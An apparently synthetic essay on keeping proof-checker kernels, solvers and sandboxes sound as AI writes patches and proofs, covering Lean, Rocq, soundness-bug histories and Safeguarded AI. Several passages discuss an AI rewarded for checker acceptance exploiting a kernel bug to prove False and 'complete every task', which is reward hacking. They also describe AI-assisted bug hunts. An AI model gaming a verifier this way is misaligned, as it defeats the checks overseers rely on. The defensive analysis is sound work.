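# Protecting the trusted code of proof checkers, solvers and sandboxes from AI-written contributions

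## What must be trusted when a computer checks a proof?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, a machine design or a theorem meets an exactly stated requirement. These proofs can have millions of steps, so people rarely check them by hand. They use a program called a verifier and rely on its result when they ship code or cite a theorem. Proof checkers and SMT solvers are verifiers in the strict sense, and sandboxes, which keep a running program within set limits, are verifiers in a looser sense.

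A verifier is itself software. Its developers make mistakes, fix them and add features, and AI systems now write some of those changes. A guarantee's trusted computing base is everything, including hardware, that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The verifier is part of that base, but most users never look at it.

### From a requirement to a verdict

Suppose an engineer wants a motor controller never to command a speed above 100 revolutions per minute. That is a requirement in English, and no computer can prove it as it stands. The engineer first has to restate it in a language with exact rules. In Lean, a programming language in which people also write proofs, a toy version fits in a few lines:

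```
def limit : Nat := 100
def clamp (x : Nat) : Nat := min x limit

theorem clamp_le (x : Nat) : clamp x ≤ limit :=
  Nat.min_le_right x limit
```

The first two lines define the limit and the controller's output, which is the smaller of the requested speed `x` and that limit. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The line that begins with `theorem` is the formal statement that, for every natural number `x`, the output is at most the limit. The last line is the proof, which only cites the library fact that the smaller of two numbers never exceeds the second. Lean then accepts the theorem or reports an error.

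Lean is a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs and checking them by computer. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and lists Isabelle, HOL Light, Mizar and Rocq (formerly Coq) among the others. An award citation from a programming-languages society, reproduced by Lean (2026), calls Lean the "de facto choice" for AI systems that reason mathematically.

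Most of a proof assistant exists for convenience. It fills in missing steps, searches the library and displays errors. One small part, the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. The rest of the system expands the user's input into a proof object, a complete record of every step, which the kernel checks. How the proof was found doesn't affect the check. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, adds in the talk *Lean* that users can export proofs and have other programs check them.

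An SMT solver, such as Z3 or cvc5, works without a human-written proof. To check that the smaller of `x` and 100 is never greater than 100, the engineer asks the solver whether any whole number `x` makes it greater. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the claim holds. Some solvers can also output a certificate, a proof object that a separate program can check. Without a certificate, the user has to trust that the solver's result is correct.

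A sandbox limits what a program can reach but does not prove anything about the program itself. When the AI company Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the blog Xena, to look at 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had generated, he put the code in a sandbox before trying to compile it. He explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that AI-written code could in theory delete all the files on his machine.

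Any of these programs can be too strict or too permissive. A proof checker that rejects a valid proof wastes some of the user's time, but one that accepts a false statement has a soundness bug, and people who rely on its result may never find out. The equivalent failure in a sandbox is an escape, where the confined program reaches something outside its limits.

Repairs to such bugs arrive as patches, which are proposed changes to a project's source code. A maintainer, who has the right to accept patches, reads each one and merges or rejects it. A patch may now come from a coding agent, an AI system that reads a codebase, edits it and runs the tests with little human help. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan of a British research programme, Nora Ammann cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take human engineers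 2 to 17 weeks.

### Why a proof of False is the worst failure

Logicians use False as the name of a statement that can never hold. A verifier that accepts a proof of False has accepted a contradiction, from which every other statement follows. To see why, suppose the verifier has accepted both a claim P and its opposite, not-P, and let Q be any statement, for instance "this controller never exceeds its limit".

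1. P holds.
2. So "P or Q" holds, since an "or" needs only one true side.
3. Not-P holds as well, which rules out the first side.
4. So Q holds.

None of the steps looked at what Q means. The reasoning would serve equally well for "this controller always exceeds its limit". In Lean it comes down to one line, which takes a proof `h` of False and returns a proof of any `Q`:

```
theorem anything (Q : Prop) (h : False) : Q := h.elim
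```

A bug can also lead to False indirectly. If it lets through a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, the ordinary proof that 2 + 2 is not 5 remains valid, and the two together give a contradiction. Logically, then, all soundness bugs in a proof assistant are equally serious, though people are more likely to run into some than others.

A mathematician trying to write a correct proof will probably never hit an obscure flaw in the checker, but an AI system rewarded in training each time the checker accepts will explore far more widely. David Dalrymple, who launched the Safeguarded AI programme, argued in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that feedback from a trusted kernel is much harder to "reward hack" (to score well on without doing the task) than feedback from software tests, because a proof has to cover every case rather than a selection of them. That seems right as long as the kernel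 is sound. If the system can reach a proof of False, the kernel's feedback becomes easier to exploit than feedback from tests, because that single proof completes every task the system could receive, while gaming a test passes only that test.

### What stands behind one accepted theorem

When Lean accepts `clamp_le`, the engineer's confidence depends on many things. The table lists them, from those a user can read to those almost nobody inspects.

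| Trusted item | What happens if it is wrong | Can a patch to Lean change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The theorem holds but means something the engineer did not intend | No, the user writes it |
| Definitions | `clamp` or `limit` fails to match the real controller | In part: the user writes these two, while Lean's own library supplies `Nat`, `min` and `≤` |
| Parser and elaborator, which turn typed text into logical terms | The kernel checks a different statement from the one on the screen | Yes |
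| Axioms, the assumptions taken without proof | An inconsistent axiom proves everything | Yes for the built-in ones; users can also add their own |
| Kernel | It accepts an invalid proof | Yes |
| Compiler | Correct kernel source becomes faulty machine code | In part: the Lean project maintains the compiler for Lean code, other projects the C and C++ compilers |
| Runtime, which manages memory and large numbers | A correct kernel computes with wrong values | Yes |
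| Operating system | The machine loads or runs something other than the kernel | No |
| Hardware | A flipped bit turns a rejection into an acceptance | No |

A patch can affect six of the nine rows, wholly or in part. Running the check again on a second machine is a fair defence against a random hardware fault, which is unlikely to recur there, but not against a bad patch, which gives the same wrong verdict on every computer that installs it.

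The proof does not appear in the table because the kernel checks every step. The engineer can therefore accept a proof from a stranger, or from an AI system that nobody trusts. A patch to the kernel is not checked this way, since nothing beneath the kernel checks the kernel's own logic. External checkers, separate programs that recheck proofs the kernel has accepted, can partly make up for this if they do not share the kernel's flaws.

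Lean's manual similarly distinguishes honest proofs, written by people who want a valid result but may make mistakes, from malicious ones, written to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It groups "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" with the malicious ones. The check marks in the editor are enough for honest work. For anything that might be malicious, the manual recommends the tool `comparator`, which checks a submitted proof against a statement the user supplies separately. This advice covers only proofs and assumes that the copy of Lean on the user's machine is the right one.

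### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel can't catch errors in the first two rows of the table. If the engineer mistypes the limit as 1000, the proof of `clamp_le` still works unchanged, because the fact it cites holds for any limit. Lean would accept a true theorem about a controller that runs the motor at ten times the intended speed.

Buzzard lists four questions to ask of any Lean code, particularly code generated by AI. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. His example on Xena is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, although the statement looks right and compiles. With a sound kernel, nobody can complete a proof of it, which reveals the mistake, but there is no such signal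 when a misstatement happens to be true.

Such mismatches occur in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. Buzzard, on Xena, notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and that he has no particular reason to expect the outstanding checks to fail. Still, a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" would have overestimated how much had been verified.

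Just reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. He thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

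The success of the proof is decent evidence that the definitions are right, because slightly wrong definitions would tend to make such an intricate theorem false and therefore unprovable. But this evidence depends entirely on the kernel. If the kernel had a soundness bug that the proof could exploit, a false statement could pass too, and the proof's success would no longer count in favour of the definitions. Wrong definitions and kernel bugs are therefore less separate weaknesses than they look, because people who stop reading statements rely more on the verifier.

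Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, which few people can check for the largest projects. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to make any claim about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The growth behind these figures is recent. Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI produced the Fermat proof in 11 days, at more than a million lines a day. AI is starting to write proofs about software too. According to de Moura, a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean early in 2026, passed its test suite and then proved the code correct for every possible input. The appeal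 of a kernel is that it removes the need for people to read the proofs, which nobody is going to do at that rate.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The most ambitious use proposed for verifiers is to make AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the motor controller, the specification might be the speed limit. The world model would have to cover the motor, its load and its sensors, none of which appear in the Lean code above.

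Most of the criticism concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs, but this gave no assurance that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk, so even perfect verification would have left about 80 percent.

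Dickson pressed the point hardest on a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make anything dangerous. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell, but Dickson argued that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body over years. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Google's researchers took years to map one millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. Even if somebody did prove a design safe, a buyer could not easily tell whether a physical machine matched it.

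Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 framework, replied in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepted most of the specific points but drew a different conclusion. He argued that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones so that proof is possible. He added that physics already has complete laws for everyday conditions, and that the engineering disciplines have working models built on them. His main aim was also narrower than Dickson's examples suggest. He wanted infrastructure that AI-driven attacks provably cannot break, meaning software without security holes and hardware that does not leak its keys. An untrusted AI would submit designs with proofs, and a trusted system would check the proofs, with little computation, before anyone used the designs. Another participant complained that Dickson had attacked a stronger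 claim about DNA than the original, which called only for synthesizers that cannot produce certain listed pathogens.

A sceptic in the same thread accepted that a program can carry a proof of its own behaviour, but asked how anyone would prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. That would first require listing every way the rest of the world can break. Omohundro's reply answers this objection less well than the ones from biology, because this one applies inside pure software, where the models are exact. The objection limits what a specification can demand, but it does not undermine the more modest claim that a given firewall or cryptographic library behaves as specified.

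The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by a maintainer of the widely used testing library Hypothesis, argued more generally that the framework has moved the problem around without solving it, since someone must still show that the world model matches reality "and that your verification is sound". The soundness of the verification has had much less attention than the accuracy of the world model. Dickson, for example, expected AI to help with proving theorems and doubted only that it would help with modelling the world. Events in 2026 have repeatedly confirmed his expectation about proving.

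The main research programme behind the proposal has since moved towards the narrower aim. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, is backing the programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in settings such as energy grids, and so build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through verified "gatekeepers". In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, judges that timely international agreement on this is now less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools, because general models were improving faster than expected. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the plan changed because rapid progress in AI had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not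 become openly available. Cybersecurity is now the first application, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists rolling funding for it.

Narrowing the focus from biology and power grids to software answers many of the critics. A proof about a firewall needs no model of the human body, so the remaining doubt is less about the world model and more about the specification and the checker. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications, which people will have to audit carefully. The planned infrastructure would store theorems in a shared database in which every entry is guaranteed true, "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". That checker is meant to run fast and in parallel, close to the AI models that generate the proofs. A person or a coding agent will have to write it, and every line that can affect a verdict becomes part of the trusted computing base.

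## How small can the trusted part of a verifier be?

Nobody reads a whole proof assistant before relying on it, so since about 1970 designers have tried to limit the code that must be trusted to a part small enough to read. They do this in two main ways. One is to write every proof out in full so that a small separate program can check it. The other is to write the proof assistant in a programming language whose rules stop code outside the kernel from creating theorems.

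### One inference, two designs

The first approach is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Lawrence Paulson (2022) quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, who define it as the "possibility of independent checking by a small program". The proof assistant saves a proof object, and anyone who doubts the proof can write their own checker for it. They then have to trust only that checker and the logic.

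The second approach takes its name from LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner first built at Stanford. By 1972 proof objects were filling the memory of its machine, which could address little more than one megabyte. For the successor system at Edinburgh, Milner decided to keep only the results and discard the proofs. To ensure that every result came from a proof, he made "theorem" an abstract data type, a kind of value that can be created only by designated functions, which here are the logic's rules of inference.

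Take a short inference about the motor controller. Let A be "the requested speed is above 100" and B be "the output is 100". Someone has proved "A implies B" and has also proved A, and now wants B. Logicians call the rule that allows this step modus ponens. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2002), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, write it as an axiom:

```
imp_e : pf (A imp B) -> pf A -> pf B.
```

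Here `pf A` is the type of proofs of A. The proof object for B is `imp_e h1 h2`, where `h1` is the stored proof of "A implies B" and `h2` is the stored proof of A. A checker handles it as follows.

1. It looks up `imp_e`, which needs a proof of an implication and then a proof of the implication's left side.
2. It works out what `h1` proves and gets "A implies B".
3. It works out what `h2` proves and compares the answer with A.
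4. It concludes that the whole expression proves B, and compares B with the theorem the author announced.

If `h2` proved some other claim, the comparison in step 3 would fail and the checker would reject the proof.

An LCF system makes the same comparison while the proof assistant runs. A simplified version of the rule in OCaml, a descendant of the language Milner designed for the purpose, looks like this:

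```
let modus_ponens (Thm ab) (Thm a) =
  match ab with
  | Imp (p, q) when p = a -> Thm q
  | _ -> failwith "rule does not apply"
```

`Thm` is a private label that marks a formula as a theorem. `modus_ponens` takes two existing theorems and checks whether the first has the form "A implies B" and the second is A. If so, it returns B with the label attached. Code elsewhere can call `modus_ponens`, but the compiler rejects any program in which that code tries to attach the label directly. The system keeps no record of how B was proved.

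In both designs, a bad patch to the proof search or the editor may waste a user's time, but it should not produce a false theorem. But an LCF system also depends on the compiler to keep the label private. It provides no certificate, as Paulson acknowledges, so a sceptic has to trust its kernel.

### The quarrel over proof objects

In July 2026, Lean's kernel and nanoda, an external checker, both accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) concluded that proof objects are a constant burden and don't help when they are needed. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had accepted. He also complained that the systems that store proofs as a precaution put the most into their kernels, which makes soundness errors more likely.

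Paulson linked to a March 2026 blog post in which de Moura makes the opposing argument, that a proof object is a certificate anyone can check. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura (2026) defended the design in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. He pointed out that fooling both programs had taken two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda caught all the other kernel mistakes that an AI search had since found.

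Paulson and de Moura disagree largely because they are worried about different people. In 2022 Paulson imagined a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and tampers with the display of formulas to hide it. He wrote that designing a proof assistant to withstand such people "smacks of paranoia". De Moura assumes that somebody will submit a malicious proof, and concludes that the kernel has to reject bad terms by itself, in its own process. This is easier with proof objects, because a separate checker only has to read data. In an LCF system a proof is a program, and checking it means running it alongside the kernel. The difference hardly matters between colleagues, but it matters a good deal for proofs from an AI system that is rewarded for acceptance, and here de Moura has the better argument. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a command with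 a `--paranoid` option that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others.

Paulson's argument about computing resources is stronger. De Moura concedes that the current way of passing proofs to external kernels does not scale to the largest projects. This resembles Milner's memory problem of 1972, but at a different scale. One of the new kernels can recheck Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, but Mathlib has only 2.5 million lines. One repository already exceeds 50 million, and members of the community are proposing libraries of more than a billion.

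Paulson's complaint about the contents of kernels is also a good one, although I would separate it from the question of stored proofs.

A system can have certificates and still have a small kernel. Appel and colleagues' checker stores complete proof objects, but its logic starts with little more than "implies" and "for all" and defines the rest from these. For example, "A and B" is defined to mean that any C that follows from A and B together is true. The rules for using "and" are then lemmas, which the checker verifies like any others.

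A kernel like Lean's is larger because data types and recursion are built into its logic. Paulson repeats Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what you want has the advantages of theft over honest toil. In Isabelle and the HOL family, developers construct data types and recursive functions from a few basic principles. Paulson admits that this is laborious, but everything they construct lies outside the kernel and cannot introduce a contradiction.

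### Counting the lines

Appel and colleagues set out to build the smallest proof checker that was still useful for a real application. Their application was proof-carrying code, in which a program for the Sparc processor arrives with a proof that it never executes an illegal instruction or touches memory outside a given range. The computer checks the proof before running the program. They measured the checker's size in lines of source code, excluding blank lines and comments. The journal version, *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003), explains that comments provide evidence about a program without adding to what a reader must trust.

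The trusted part came to 2,668 lines. Of these, 1,865 describe the logic, the processor and the meaning of "safe", and 803 are C code. The parser takes up 428 lines of the C, and checking types and comparing terms takes only 167. The team used no library functions, because an adversary might exploit a bug in one.

Figures for Lean are rougher. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) asked the Lean community how many lines of code users have to trust. The mathematician Floris van Doorn gave an estimate but warned that parts of it might be wrong. He did not think the official kernel was designed to be as small as possible, and he said the boundary between it and the rest of the code was blurred.

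| Program | Date of figure | Lines | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues' checker | 2002 | 2,668 | Exact count without blanks or comments; includes the processor model and safety statement |
| nanoda and lean4lean, external checkers for Lean | 2025 | 6,000 to 8,000 each | Van Doorn's estimate; includes code for displaying formulas |
| Lean's official kernel | 2025 | About 20,000 | Van Doorn's estimate, with no counting method |
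| SpecialJ, a Java system with proof-carrying code | 2002 | 36,000 | Trusted code, as Appel and colleagues report it |
| Other Java virtual machines | 2002 | 50,000 to 200,000 | Trusted code, measured by Wang and Appel |

Most of the lines in the first figure describe a Sparc processor, which a Lean kernel doesn't need to do. A fairer comparison would count only the C code and the axioms for logic and arithmetic, about 1,100 lines. Paulson recommends HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, because their kernels make few assumptions, but he gives no line counts for them.

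The difference in size could mean several more bugs. Appel and colleagues cite Ed Felten's finding that the first web browsers to run Java averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 1,100 lines would contain about a third of a bug, and 20,000 lines six or seven. This estimate is very crude, because early browsers are a poor guide to code written by logicians, but it is not absurdly high. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) list twelve kernel changes, including five labelled as fixing soundness bugs or issues and a sixth labelled as fixing a possible one.

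A small checker also makes it easier to answer a question that the computer scientist Randy Pollack raised in the 1990s about what it takes to believe a machine-checked proof. One difficulty is that the compiler may be faulty or malicious. According to Appel and colleagues, Pollack suggested writing the checker in a widely used language, compiling it with several compilers and running every resulting program on the proof. They added that somebody could read the machine code compiled from their 803 lines. This would be tedious but possible, though it is hard to imagine anyone doing it for 20,000 lines.

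Line counts measure how hard a program is to read, not how much damage one line can do. One careless axiom could make Appel and colleagues' logic inconsistent, so the logic needs its own justification, separate from the code. Lean's logic is well justified. Earlier work had shown that it is consistent exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinities, is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) went further and showed that the two systems prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which covers the natural numbers and sets of them. A mathematician who accepts that set theory therefore has little reason to doubt Lean's logic and can concentrate on whether the kernel implements it correctly.

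### What makes a kernel grow

Lean's manual calls the kernel minimal, meaning that it only checks proof terms. It can be minimal in this sense and still have van Doorn's 20,000 lines, because checking a term in Lean's logic involves a lot of work. *What is the kernel?*, a chapter in a guide for people who write their own checkers, lists the parts, including universe levels, inductive types and the code for deciding whether two expressions are equal.

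Arithmetic is the simplest example. In the logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another number, so 5,634 is zero with 5,634 successors. Calculating with numbers in that form would be far too slow, so Lean's kernel passes the calculation to a fast library, usually GMP. The library becomes part of the trusted computing base but adds little to the kernel's line count. Appel and colleagues faced the same problem and allowed only 32-bit numbers and single facts such as 456 + 25 = 481. This took 55 lines of C and, by their estimate, avoided millions of lines of axioms. They turned down a ready-made extension for fractions that had 1,950 lines. Building in some arithmetic therefore seems well worth it, provided the developers add only what the proofs need.

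Nested inductive types cost more. An inductive type is one that the user defines by listing the ways to build its values, and it is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition. A tree whose branches form a list of trees is the standard example:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

The kernel must check that the definition is harmless, since some circular definitions lead to contradictions, and then produce a rule for reasoning about all trees. Lean's kernel does this by translating the definition into an auxiliary one without nesting and checking that instead. The Collatz bug came from this translation. *Nested Inductive Types for Rocq and Lean* (2026), a conference talk, argues that neither system supports such types adequately, even with all this code, and proposes a new test for which definitions to allow.

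Lean arranges its types in numbered universe levels, each belonging to the next one up, because a type of all types, including itself, would make the logic inconsistent. Statements belong to the lowest level, called `Prop`. Users can write definitions that work at any level, so the kernel has to compare formulas containing unknown levels. It matters whether such a formula can equal `Prop`, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal but does not treat any two numbers, for example, as equal. One of the soundness fixes in version 4.33.0 concerned this question.

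The rule about equal proofs could move out of the kernel. *Lean4Less discussion thread* (Rish Vaishnav, 2025) describes a tool that translates Lean proofs for a kernel with fewer built-in equalities. Where Lean's kernel would accept two expressions as equal without a proof, the translated version includes an explicit proof that they are equal, which may rely on an added axiom. This makes the checker simpler and the proofs longer, the same trade-off that Paulson recommends.

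Lean's developers are reworking the official kernel under what de Moura calls the kernel renovation plan. By mid-October 2026 Arthur Adjedj had submitted several of the patches. According to de Moura's announcement, which does not list the patches, Joachim Breitner reviews each one, makes sure that con-leche, a separate kernel with a machine-checked proof of consistency, implements the same change, and then repairs that proof. Adjedj is also working on even simpler kernels to make the specification easier to validate.

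### Which patches should be hard to merge

A project cannot apply stricter rules to soundness-critical patches until it has decided which files are critical. Lean keeps its kernel in a separate source folder. Mr Proof (2025), a user of its online forum, pointed others to this folder when they wanted to inspect the code. Lean's release notes also label kernel fixes by whether they affect soundness and whether users of `comparator` were exposed. These labels help users decide how urgently to upgrade, but they are added after the patch is merged.

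A rule that covers only the kernel's folder would also miss the runtime and the arithmetic library. The fast arithmetic has to agree with the definitions of the same operations in Lean's standard library, so edits to those definitions deserve the same scrutiny as edits to the kernel. In an LCF system, the list of trusted code has an easier starting point to find, the module that defines the theorem type. The list must still include the code that this module calls and the compiler that keeps the type's constructor private.

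Within the critical files, whether a change makes the kernel accept more proofs matters more than how long the change is. A sound kernel stays sound if a change only makes it reject more proofs, but if it starts to accept proofs it used to reject, somebody has to show that all of them are valid. Several of the August changes to Lean were of the safer kind, including one that makes the kernel reject any name containing `_nested`, because such names could clash with those it generates internally. Users who had innocently picked such a name would have to change it, but that is a small inconvenience compared with leaving a soundness bug open.

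Appel and colleagues restricted their checker further. They described only part of the Sparc's instruction set and treated every other instruction as illegal, so the checker rejected some safe programs. They judged this inconvenient for compiler writers but harmless to safety. Lean seems to have had a similar gap for years. On 3 December 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on Mathstodon, with an "I think!", that the latest nightly build has a transitive equality check. Previously the kernel could accept that a equals b and b equals c but fail to recognise that a equals c. If that is right, Mathlib grew to 2.5 million lines on a kernel that missed some valid equalities, and its contributors worked around them.

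These arguments don't justify freezing a kernel. De Moura's team pushed a fix for the Collatz bug within an hour of the report, and a compulsory waiting period would have left users exposed for longer. The renovation also requires many changes now so that there is less code to trust later. Maintainers could reasonably accept a patch quickly once a reviewer has confirmed that it only adds a check, and demand much more of a patch that adds a feature or an optimisation.

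Lean now ships with five kernels, and adding a feature that changes what counts as a valid proof may require work on all of them and on the consistency proof that Breitner maintains. A contributor, human or AI, can often avoid this work by putting the feature in the untrusted part of the system and having it generate a longer proof from the existing rules, which the kernel checks like any other.

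## How have proof kernels failed in practice?

Almost every major proof assistant has accepted a proof of False at some point. Until very recently, people wrote all the faulty code, so it is fairer to judge AI-written patches against this record than against perfection. The fullest public account of these bugs comes from Rocq.

### Rocq's list of critical bugs

The developers of Coq, now called Rocq, record the serious flaws found since version 8.0 (2004) in *critical-bugs.md*, a file kept with the source code. The copy shipped with version 8.20 in 2024 has 55 entries, or between two and three a year. Of these, 49 describe fixed bugs and 6 describe open ones. Most entries give the component, the affected versions and who found the bug, and many include a guess at how easily a user could trigger it by accident.

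The largest group, 19 of the 49 fixed bugs, was in what the developers call conversion machines, which decide whether two expressions compute to the same value, as 2 + 2 and 4 do. Rocq has a plain machine and two faster ones, and most of these bugs were in the faster ones. One of the faster machines could not tell some constructors (the basic ways to build a type's values) apart when a type had more than 256 of them. Another bug made all three machines multiply large numbers incorrectly on 32-bit computers. Of the other 30 bugs, seven involved universe levels, six the basic typing rules, six clashes with library axioms, five the module system and six other areas.

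Some of these bugs lasted for years. One of the fast machines compared the wrong parts of two function types for more than six years, from version 8.5 to version 8.16.0. The list rates the risk as "systematic". Four entries come from a single change on 23 May 2006, which added template polymorphism, a feature that lets one definition, such as that of lists, work at several universe levels. The developers fixed one of its bugs in 2011, another in 2014 and a third in August 2019. The third fix missed a variant, which Gaëtan Gilbert found and fixed that November.

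Rocq includes a separate program, coqchk, which rechecks compiled files. The list records no affected version of coqchk for 27 of its 55 entries, mostly because coqchk leaves out the fast machines. A developer named Tassi ran coqchk on a large mathematics library and discovered that Rocq was failing to save some universe constraints, which the team fixed in March 2014. This looks like a counterexample to Paulson's remark that he knew of no independent checker catching an error that a kernel had let through, although coqchk comes from the same project and is only partly independent.

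Most of the six open entries are hard to exploit. An exception is a flaw in `Print Assumptions`, the command that lists everything a theorem assumes. It can fail to report that part of a proof was built with universe checking switched off. The developers have known about this for years, and VulnCheck, a company that catalogues security flaws, still lists it as unfixed in 2026. Running coqchk exposes the problem.

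### Why the histories are hard to compare

Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Paulson wrote about some of them in January 2026 and conceded in July that a "new and monstrous bug" might turn up tomorrow. But ranking the systems by their bug counts would be a mistake.

The projects count different kinds of bugs. Rocq's list includes contradictory library axioms, gaps in the assumption report and flaws that affect only coqchk. Lean's release notes label kernel fixes by their effect on soundness, but faults in Lean's compiler or runtime appear elsewhere, even if they can also lead to a proof of False.

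Communities also differ in how they report inconsistencies. Makarius, a long-time Isabelle developer, complained on a mailing list about "rumors and private mailing threads", going back to summer 2014, on whether Isabelle/HOL was inconsistent. He said he routinely saw people on the Coq list discuss real logical breakdowns without much excitement. A community that treats inconsistencies as ordinary maintenance will probably record more of them.

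A proof checker may have few known bugs because few people have looked for them. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News reported finding soundness bugs in a couple of the main verifiers for Metamath, a very simple system, and attributed them to how few people had ever read the code. Lean's early record needs the same caution. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that Lean's developers had found very few soundness bugs over many years. At least one serious bug was in the kernel for much of that time.

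None of these histories includes the number of kernel patches the project merged over the same period, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate per patch. Comparing human and AI authors would require that rate.

Soundness bugs seem to have done little practical damage. In a discussion started by Schmalz (2012), Paulson wrote that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug in a prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. But his remark covers honest users, not anyone searching for bugs.

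### An AI search for proofs of False

In March 2026 a researcher named Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, with hints from experts, to search for proofs of False in Rocq and Lean checkers. About 72 hours of computing produced seven in Rocq, two in the external Lean checker nanoda, one in the external Lean checker lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

One of the bugs credited to Stérin was in Rocq's guard checker, which makes sure recursive functions eventually stop. If Rocq accepted a definition like f(n) = f(n) + 1, f(0) would equal its own successor, which contradicts arithmetic. Rocq prevents this by requiring each recursive call to work on a smaller argument, but the checker missed some calls between recursive functions. According to VulnCheck, the bug was introduced in Coq 8.20 and fixed in Rocq 9.2.0. A proof that exploited the bug used no extra axioms, and `Print Assumptions` reported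 nothing unusual.

VulnCheck's other entries from 2026 lie close by:

- The guard checker also failed to track recursive calls made through functions passed as arguments, a flaw that version 9.2.0 fixed too.
- It trusted information about a type's structure that an earlier step had corrupted. A fix for this one, credited to Yann Leray, was still waiting to be merged in August.
- The module system failed to restore a safety setting. A user can switch off universe checking inside a module, and it should come back on when the module closes. Rocq kept two copies of the setting and restored only one, so the kernel went on accepting inconsistent universe levels while reporting that the check was active. By October, Red Hat's bug tracker listed it as fixed in Fedora's package of Rocq 9.3.0.

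A contributor to the Coq Discourse thread *What do you think of axioms?* had predicted roughly this, naming advanced uses of the guard condition and the module system as old, poorly understood features that might still hide critical bugs. The post treats one of the template polymorphism bugs as still open, so it must date from before August 2019. The people who knew the code had a good idea of where it was weak, but nobody had searched those parts thoroughly enough.

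Seven proofs of False in three days is a lot compared with two or three list entries a year, but the expert hints make it hard to say how many the model would have found alone. The failure to find any in Lean's kernel deserves even less weight. According to the security researcher Jonathan Brossard, the bug behind the Collatz case affected every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0, so it was present during Stérin's search, which missed it.

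### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Lean's series of problems began on 22 July 2026, when its developers released a fix for bug 14484, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that an attacker could exploit the bug only through a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file and can send definitions straight to the kernel. The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where a hostile program already has cruder ways to fake a result. Users of the recommended tool `comparator` were safe.

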